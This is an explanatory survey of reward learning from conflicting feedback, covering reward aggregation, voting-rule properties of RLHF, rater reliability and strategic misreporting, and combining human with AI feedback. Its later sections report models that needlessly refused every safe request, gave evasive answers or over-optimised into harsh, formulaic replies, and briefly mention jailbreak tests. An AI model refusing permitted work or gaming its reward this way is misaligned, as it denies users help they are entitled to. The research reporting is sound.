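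Another common method treats each source's weights as the true weights plus normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the sources give cake weights of 3 and 0, the combined estimate is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both numbers would be the same if each source had given 1.5, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't reflect how much the sources disagree.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict, and to keep its options open until it can learn more. They set four requirements for the combined distribution over reward functions:

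- It should include every reward function that takes the weight for each feature from one source or the other, because a source may be wrong about cake and right about pasta.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest, an assistant should consider that she may want one in between.
- It should keep the behaviour on which the sources agree. If both lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't need to ask about soap.
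- It should make the two sources' preferred behaviours about equally likely, so that one source does not win merely because its numbers are larger.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines two reward functions through the behaviour they produce instead of averaging their weights. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of attempts in which 30% of the agents maximise the first reward and the rest maximise the second. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions produces a distribution over reward functions. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose reward takes some weights from one source and some from the other.

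| Requirement | Adding the rewards | Normal noise | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight can come from either source | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour on which sources agree | Only if they agree on all behaviour | No | Yes | Only if every mixture of their weights agrees too |
| Balance between the sources | No | No | Yes | Yes |

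Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that following any reward function from MIRD's distribution gives a true return at least as high as following the worse of the two sources. The proof assumes that the agent plans in the same slightly random way as the simulated agents. The guarantee is modest because the worse source may be very bad, but they show that no method of this kind can have a stronger one.

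No method in the table meets all four requirements, and a small simulated kitchen shows why. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for cake or toast, and it can't undo either step. One source gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Following either source alone would lead to cake or toast, so with MIRD the robot makes dough, which can become either. With MIRD-IF it leaves the flour alone, because both 3s might be mistakes and pasta might be best. Which behaviour is better depends on how likely it is that both sources are wrong, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

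Caution can also stop the robot from doing anything useful. In another test, one source rewarded only toast, and the other gave a smaller reward only for cake. The sensible plan was to make dough and wait, but adding the two rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF handled the imbalance best, though they sometimes left the robot doing nothing because the reward functions they found could give dough a negative value. The methods are also far from practical use, since each sample requires solving a separate learning problem and the tests used a small grid whose rules the robot knew.

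### Experiments with several types of feedback

Early attempts to learn from more than one type of feedback mostly combined demonstrations with comparisons. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a system to play Atari games using demonstrations first and then comparisons. Jeon and colleagues later had a simulated robot request whichever type was expected to be more informative. Demonstrations were best early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining the result, which supports the order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand.

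In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving. They used ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, as well as descriptions, which gave a value to a group of similar situations and actions, and preferences between two such groups. A program generated all the feedback. It computed ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward, and took demonstrations and corrections from expert agents trained on that reward. The researchers trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 examples of each type.

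Descriptions and preferences between groups generally worked best, though they would be hard to collect from people. Demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from it. In the Humanoid task, for instance, agents performed nearly as well as the experts even when their reward models correlated poorly with the true reward.

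Metz, Geiszl and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models, in one version giving less weight to models that were less certain. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average did as well as the best single feedback type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse, despite using about six times as much feedback. In preliminary tests on HalfCheetah, every pair of types that excluded corrections scored higher than either type alone, while adding corrections, the weakest type there, tended to lower the score. Choosing which sources to include therefore mattered more than including as many as possible.

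Averaging may have been part of the problem. Reward models that learn from different types of feedback can have different scales and zero points, and these arbitrary differences affect the average. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. Each type has its own probability formula, as in Jeon and colleagues' approach. A stop, for example, becomes more likely as the robot's recent mistakes add up. The table shows the return under the true reward, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

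| Task | Best single type | Average of separate models | One model for all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 59.9 | 93.5 |

The joint model beat averaging in all four tasks, but demonstrations alone did even better in the lunar lander task. The comparison with single types also gave the joint model an advantage, because it received every type's feedback at once. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback constant, a single informative type often beat a mixture of all four types on the grids, but mixtures matched or beat the best single type in the continuous-control tasks.

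They also tested what happens when the model of one source is wrong, for instance because the person is noisier than the formula assumes. On the grids with a cliff and with sparse reward, the joint model kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty source was comparisons, ratings or stops, while a model that learned from the faulty source alone kept as little as 22%. When the faulty source was demonstrations, which the joint model relied on most, it kept only 38% to 50%, about the same as when all four sources were faulty. All the feedback came from one true reward, with errors added, so these experiments don't cover a person like Alice, whose words and choices contradict each other.

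### Estimating how reliable each source is

Recent methods estimate reliability from the feedback itself, instead of assuming a value of β. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α for each source k along with the reward:

P(source k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₖ(r(A) − r(B)))

A source with positive trust tends to prefer the better option, and one with zero trust chooses at random. A source with negative trust tends to prefer the worse option, so if it chooses A over B, that is evidence that B is better. A consistently wrong source is therefore as useful as a consistently right one, if the method can distinguish the two.

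The data alone cannot show which sources are reliable and which reverse their preferences. Flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so three reliable sources and one reversed source look the same as one reliable source and three reversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in all sources and a reward of zero everywhere, so that the majority determines the direction of the first update. The method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable sources and one reversed source, but never did with one reliable source and three reversed ones. The success rate with three reliable sources fell from 100% to 36% when the reward model began with large random values.

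Reliability can also vary within one source. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own β, based on how reliable the judgement is likely to be. The robot's owner might get a high β for spotting a broken vase and a low β for judging which of two long cleaning routines was more thorough.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each rater gives each label when a particular answer is truly better. It alternates between estimating the true preferences and estimating the raters' reliability, then gives more weight in training to judgements that reliable raters agree on. The method explicitly assumes that a true preference exists. Metz and colleagues point out that this may be false for matters of taste, such as what looks beautiful. A rater with unusual but consistent tastes could then look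 unreliable, and a method that allows negative trust might count that person's votes in reverse.

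## Combining feedback from several people

Most systems that train on human feedback do not estimate how reliable each rater is. Designers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, as if a single person had made them all. This matters because raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% for a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. That is even lower than the rate among InstructGPT's contractors.

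### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it.

Suppose 100 people compare three responses to a prompt. Of these, 51 rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A.

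| Response | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Borda score | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 | 51% | 0 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 | 24.5% | −0.80 |

B wins, although a majority of 51 to 49 prefers A to B and the same majority prefers A to C.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the data as well as it can, each response's predicted share of comparisons won equals its actual share. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given rival, so it must also have won a larger share. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by share of comparisons won, which is the Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model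 that can give any response any score. The version with equal points also assumes that people compare every pair equally often.

The fitted rewards predict that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. No single scale could match all three results, because A's narrow wins over B and C require all three to have similar rewards, but B beats C every time, which requires a large gap. Training then magnifies the error. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1, the best policy produces B 99.9% of the time.

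Either winner is defensible. A is the first choice of a majority and would win a vote against either rival. B is nobody's last choice, while 49 people consider A the worst of the three. The rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. B makes people happier on average if the 51 like A only slightly better than B and the other 49 can't stand A, but A does if the 51 love it and the others hardly care. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that have both strong supporters and strong opponents.

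The result also depends on which responses people compare. Without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49. Adding a near-copy of a response can also change the winner. Suppose 70 people rank the responses A, B, C and 30 rank them B, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A comes first. If the language model also produces a paraphrase of C, B beats both versions every time. Its share rises to 77% while A's stays at 70%, so B comes first. Language models produce many paraphrases, and their number has little to do with what people want. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses with close neighbours, but as Halpern and colleagues point out, the designer then has to decide what counts as close. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists indifference to majorities and vulnerability to copies among the problems that language model training inherits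 from voting.

Many developers reduce the ratings for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This changes the aggregation rule to Copeland, which ranks each response by how many rivals it beats by a majority. In the original example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. Taking the majority vote first, which looks like routine data cleaning, can therefore determine whether A or B wins.

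### Errors and differences in values

Pooling feedback works well when people's disagreements come from mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the noise in people's judgements is independent and has the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks the responses by their average value to people. More data helps, and so does knowing who makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and they err independently. If the first prefers B and the other two prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of B (9 to 1.5 × 1.5), even though a majority vote would choose A.

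Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students about applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 users lose 1 point of value from reading about it, and the other 20 gain 20 points each because they learn how they can afford college. Including the information adds 3.2 points per user on average, but 80% of users prefer to leave it out, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. Collecting more comparisons would not change this result. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement between raters would make it worse, because they would mistake the low-income students' disagreement for carelessness.

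Asking the same person twice helps separate slips from differences in values, since a slip is unlikely to recur and a judgment based on values should. The test is imperfect because people can also hold false beliefs consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that people may have no settled preference to measure. Someone with no view on two nearly identical summaries will still pick one if the form requires it, and no method of combining answers can recover an opinion the person never had.

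Studies of large groups suggest that much of the disagreement comes from differences in values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about chatbots vary with the person and the context. It also cites Ali and colleagues (2026), who found that the demographic mix of raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can all change how a trained model behaves. Recruitment therefore matters as well as the voting rule, because later weighting cannot add the views of a group that nobody asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the policy does not optimise society's preferences if the contractors do not represent the public.

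### Learning a distribution of scores

One response to the problem is to have the reward model record disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. In one version the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of people prefer A. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

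They tested both on the Anthropic comparisons. Raters had judged half of these by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the data given to the reward model did not show which criterion they had used. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. Cautious scoring means using the 1st percentile of the distribution instead of its average.

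| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Matches people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, evenly spaced scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, evenly spaced scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

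The distributions helped only when scoring was cautious, but they also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A designer who saw such a drop would know to look for a hidden cause. The experiment tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values.

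A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that half of people love and half hate. Wang and colleagues instead use diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this gives a sample of scores that can have several peaks. The scores tended to have more distinct peaks where repeated human ratings showed more disagreement. Policies trained with the model as their reward also improved.

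Training still needs one number per response, so someone has to decide how to summarise the distribution of scores. Using the lowest score suits jailbreaks, where the worst judgement of a response should decide, but it would not help the low-income students. If leaving out the grant information scores 0 with everyone and including it has a lowest score of −1, a chatbot trained this way would learn to leave it out.

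### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed maximising the reward of whichever group the policy serves worst:

J(π) = min over groups u of E[r_u(p, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here r_u is the reward model for group u, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. To find the groups, the method first starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. During policy training, it updates the policy to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

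To test it, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play 60 raters from two groups with different preferences. They also trained ordinary pooled reward models on data in which one group outnumbered the other. The table shows how often each pooled model predicted a group's choices correctly, and how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained policy's responses over the original model's.

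| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even when the minority was one in three, the pooled model predicted that group's choices no better than chance. The advantage of MaxMin-RLHF is less certain. It seems to have used equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the 8-point gap amounts to about four of the 50 test prompts. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

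A deeper problem is that identifying the "worst-off" group requires comparable scores across groups, and pairwise comparisons do not fix the zero point of a reward. Suppose both groups of students score leaving out the grant information at 0. Including it scores −1 for the high-income group and 20 for the low-income group, so the lowest score is −1 and the method leaves it out. Now subtract 20 from both of the low-income group's scores. The new scores predict exactly the same choices, but leaving the information out now scores −20 for that group, so the method includes it. The outcome therefore depends on zero points that the designer has to choose.

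### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that designers should choose a voting rule for the properties they want it to have. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, starts from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s. He set two conditions for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a common ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the common ranking should too, and its order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that always meets both conditions is to copy the ranking of one fixed person. The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why removing C changed the winner between A and B.

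Reasonable rules for combining rankings can each pick a different winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 4 people rank three options in the order A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B.

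A policy can also respond to such a cycle by mixing its answers. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, without using a single reward. In this example, that policy would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. When a majority prefers one response to each of the others, as with A in the 51-to-49 example, the policy always gives that response.

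Even a property that seems trivial can fail once a reward model has to generalise. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model which adds up weighted features can rank one response above another when every rater prefers the second. Suppose a model scores only length and politeness. Of 100 people, 60 want longer answers and 40 want shorter ones, and everyone slightly prefers politeness. They compare four answers:

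- a short one
- a copy of it that is 0.01 units more polite
- one that is 1 unit longer than the first and equally polite
- one that is 3 units longer than the first and 1 unit more polite

Everyone prefers the polite copy of an answer to the original. In every other pair, 60% choose the longer answer, regardless of the difference in length. To fit this constant 60%, the model has to limit the longest answer's score, which it does by penalising politeness. The best fit gives about 0.28 points per unit of length and −0.34 per unit of politeness, so the original scores higher than the copy everyone prefers. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to more flexible reward models.

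### Separate rewards for different users

A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. In one common design, the reward for user i is a weighted sum of shared components:

r_i(y) = w_i1 r_1(y) + w_i2 r_2(y) + …

Everyone's comparisons help train the components, such as one for brevity and one for warmth. A handful of comparisons from a new user is then enough to estimate that user's weights. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the comparisons come from an anonymous crowd but the system should still adapt to individuals.

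In 2025, Halpern and three colleagues proposed using a small set of reward models whose scores reproduce the split of opinion in the population. If 80% of people would leave out the grant information, about 80% of the reward models should give a higher score to the answer without it. The chatbot can then show several answers, write a compromise, or pick one of the models at random each time. Picking at random preserves the population's range of views, but a low-income student would read about the grant in only one conversation out of five.

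Choosing a model for each user would serve that student better, though the system would then have to learn or ask about family income. Personal rewards can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want limits on personalisation. Separate rewards don't help when people share the outcome, as in the household whose residents want the same book on different shelves.

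### How far pooling can fall below the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how well pooled feedback serves people on average. They measure this by the distortion, the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, so a distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the value they could have had. They assume that each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where β sets how consistent the choices are. With β = 5, someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

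Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.5 for β = 5. The reason is that the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong does not change a person's choices ten times as much. A few people who care intensely about one response can then be hidden behind many who slightly prefer the others.

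The distortion of Nash learning never exceeds D. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of standard RLHF can exceed D but never D² (about 6.4 when β = 5). When the policy may move only a limited distance from the reference model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning is still D.

A version of their example with β = 10 shows how this can happen. Almost everyone values response a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. One person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, and both a and b almost always lose to it, but b loses slightly less often because of its rare supporters. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference model almost never produces c, the policy can't move far enough from the reference model to reach c, so it chooses b over a, although a is worth about 500 times as much on average.

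This requires c to appear more than 20,000 times as often as a or b in the comparisons but hardly ever in the reference model's responses. Developers often collect comparisons of responses from a model close to the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses come from the reference model itself. The bounds describe worst cases, so they don't measure the welfare loss from existing chatbots.

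Slightly richer data could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two linked comparisons from each person can, under certain assumptions, reveal how preferences are distributed across the population. A designer could then maximise the average, protect the worst-off or pursue some other goal. Recording which comparisons came from the same person could therefore be more useful than collecting additional anonymous ones. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

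### Raters who misreport their preferences

All of these methods assume that people answer honestly, but a rater who knows how the system combines answers may have reason to lie. In the example of the 51 and the 49, A's supporters can make A win by pretending to like B least. If they rank the responses A, C, B, the Borda scores become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who each want the final policy to suit themselves. They assume that each rater's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the method fits a reward to each rater's answers separately. In one of their examples, put here in household terms, one resident cares only about speed and another only about quiet. A careful cleaning routine scores 0.5 for each, and a fast one scores 0.75 for speed and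 0 for quiet. If both answer honestly, the careful routine wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first resident answers as if they disliked quiet as much as they like speed, this cancels out the second resident's preference for quiet. The fast routine then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, although its score for the second resident is 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that MaxMin-RLHF is open to similar manipulation.

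Ruling out such lies completely can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if honesty is always a rater's best strategy, the policy achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which the only rules immune to lying are very crude ones that follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

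Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. Suppose three people's weights on quietness are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. If the first reports −100 instead of 0, the average drops from 0.23 to −33.1, but the median stays at 0.2. The gain from lying shrinks as each rater provides more comparisons, as long as these cover the possible behaviours well. The guarantee also requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is rarely exactly true. For example, a robot that cleans faster usually makes more noise.

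Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the policy approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This depends on the median weight being close to the average, which holds when people's weights are spread evenly around the middle but not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. If 80% of students put a weight of −1 on grant information and 20% put a weight of 20 on it, the average is 3.2 but the median is −1, so the chatbot would again leave the information out, however many students take part.

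## Combining human feedback with judgements by AI models

Collecting comparisons from many people takes time and money. A language model can make the same comparisons from written instructions, and training on its judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers have combined the two kinds of feedback in several ways. They can have people and a model each judge a different quality, add a model's score to a score learned from people, or send each comparison to whichever judge is more likely to get it right.

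### Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had people compare responses for helpfulness and a language model compare responses for harmlessness. The model followed 16 written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

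Bai and colleagues began with a model that people had trained only to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. A second model learned to imitate the rewritten answers and then produced pairs of responses to similar prompts. A feedback model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, again with a random principle, and the probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a single reward model on all of them.

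Each pair of responses had labels from only one source, but the reward model gives every response a single score, so its scores trade the two qualities off against each other. Nobody set a weight for this trade-off. The balance depends on the number of comparisons of each kind and on how confident the labels are. If a label gives one response a probability of p, the Bradley-Terry model fits it best with a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99% and 0.41 for one of 60%.

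When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and this led the policies to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, this keeps the gap for any one label at 0.41 or less, so it works much like giving the AI's judgements a low weight.

Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human feedback alone, showed a clear trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Those trained only to be helpful also helped with harmful requests, and those trained to be harmless as well often gave evasive answers. The new models were almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged them less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness. The trade-off did not disappear, however. Reward models trained on human comparisons gave the answers higher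 scores for harmlessness and lower scores for helpfulness after each additional round of rewriting.

The comparison with human labels was also uneven. The crowdworkers who judged the finished models were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. Anthropic had collected its human harmlessness labels earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasiveness. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from better instructions rather than better judgement.

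The new models could also overoptimise: with too much training, they became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help.

### Adding an AI score to a human-trained one

A principle that asks for the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted OpenAI's models to follow a more detailed policy about which requests to refuse and in what tone. They broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A grader model answers yes or no to each, and its probability of answering yes becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. The reward for a response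 is

R = R_human + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_human comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, none of which involved unsafe requests. The policy supplies a ranking for each type of request. If the model should refuse, a short polite refusal comes first, a refusal that scolds the user comes lower, and a response with the forbidden content comes last. Mu and colleagues generated four responses of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and chose the weights w to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs in which the policy ranks response a above response b:

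max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the human-trained score favours harmful instructions, as in the second column below, weights of 3.7 on refusing and −1.2 on scolding put the three responses in the right order, one point apart.

| Response | Human-trained score | Refuses | Scolds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
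| Short polite refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Refusal that scolds | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Harmful instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Because the fit uses the reward model's actual scores, it adapts to their arbitrary scale. Two responses with the same φ values are still ranked by their human-trained scores, so human preferences decide whatever the policy leaves open. However, the ranking is only reliable for scores like those in the fitting data. If training produced harmful instructions with a human-trained score of 4.5, they would rank above the polite refusal.

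For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model on safety ratings from experienced annotators. The first version refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few examples of needless refusals with low ratings. They added more of these examples and trained again. The first two columns of results in the table come from researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written each response. The third comes from an automatic check of responses to unsafe prompts in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

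| Training data | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | No unsafe content (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness comparisons | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| The same, with human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| The same, with rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues emphasise a combined score that counts both kinds of error equally. The model with rule-based rewards scores 97.1, and the one trained on human safety ratings scores 91.7. A developer who worries more about unsafe content might prefer the model trained on human safety ratings, because on the WildChat prompts the model with rule-based rewards produced unsafe content about 20 times as often (4.0% against 0.2%).

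Other tests suggest that each source helped. Adding the rule-based score to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety ratings reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points. Removing the human-trained score on safety-related prompts slightly increased needless refusals. The method also needs a capable grader, because smaller graders led to more needless refusals. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 44%.

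A model that checks responses against written criteria in this way is called a rubric grader. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that health applications now use such graders with criteria written by experts. On narrow questions, their judgements can closely match those of people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a grader and human annotators agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a response broke a particular rule, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. Mu and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to judgements such as the quality of an essay. They suggest that rules could forbid slang while human comparisons cover the essay's coherence.

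### Sending each comparison to a person or a model

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used people only for comparisons that an AI judge had probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labelled all the comparisons, and a reward model learned from its labels. A reward model learns the general pattern in its data more easily than the exceptions. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once picks an inaccurate one, the reward model may give that summary −1 and the accurate one 1. The summary that GPT-4o chose then scores 2 points lower than the one it rejected, which suggests that the label is wrong.

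Xu and colleagues sorted the comparisons by this gap. They kept GPT-4o's label when the chosen response scored clearly higher, and reversed it without human review when the chosen response scored much lower. People labelled comparisons with gaps close to those of the reversed ones, where GPT-4o's labels were doubtful. Xu and colleagues then trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the GPT-4o labels they had kept. After several rounds, they used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

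They tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses and on summaries of Reddit posts, using the datasets' existing labels as the human labels. People supplied 6% of the labels for the chatbot responses and 7% for the summaries. The table shows how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the resulting policy's responses to those of the model before preference training.

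| Source of labels | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage over purely human labels to leaving out noisy comparisons, so cleaning the human data in the same way might close the gap. They chose to stop at a share of 6% to 7% because each additional batch of human labels brought a smaller improvement, so this share isn't a general optimum.

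How the human labels were added to the data mattered more than how many there were. After five rounds on the chatbot data, with human labels repeated and doubtful AI labels removed, the reward model predicted human choices 87.7% of the time. Without those two steps, it predicted them 75.8% of the time, almost the same as with no human labels at all (75.7%).

The method finds isolated mistakes better than systematic ones. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn that preference and score longer answers clearly higher, so those comparisons would not be sent to people for review. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check might reveal that the judge is badly wrong in general, but it could easily miss a bias that affects one kind of prompt.

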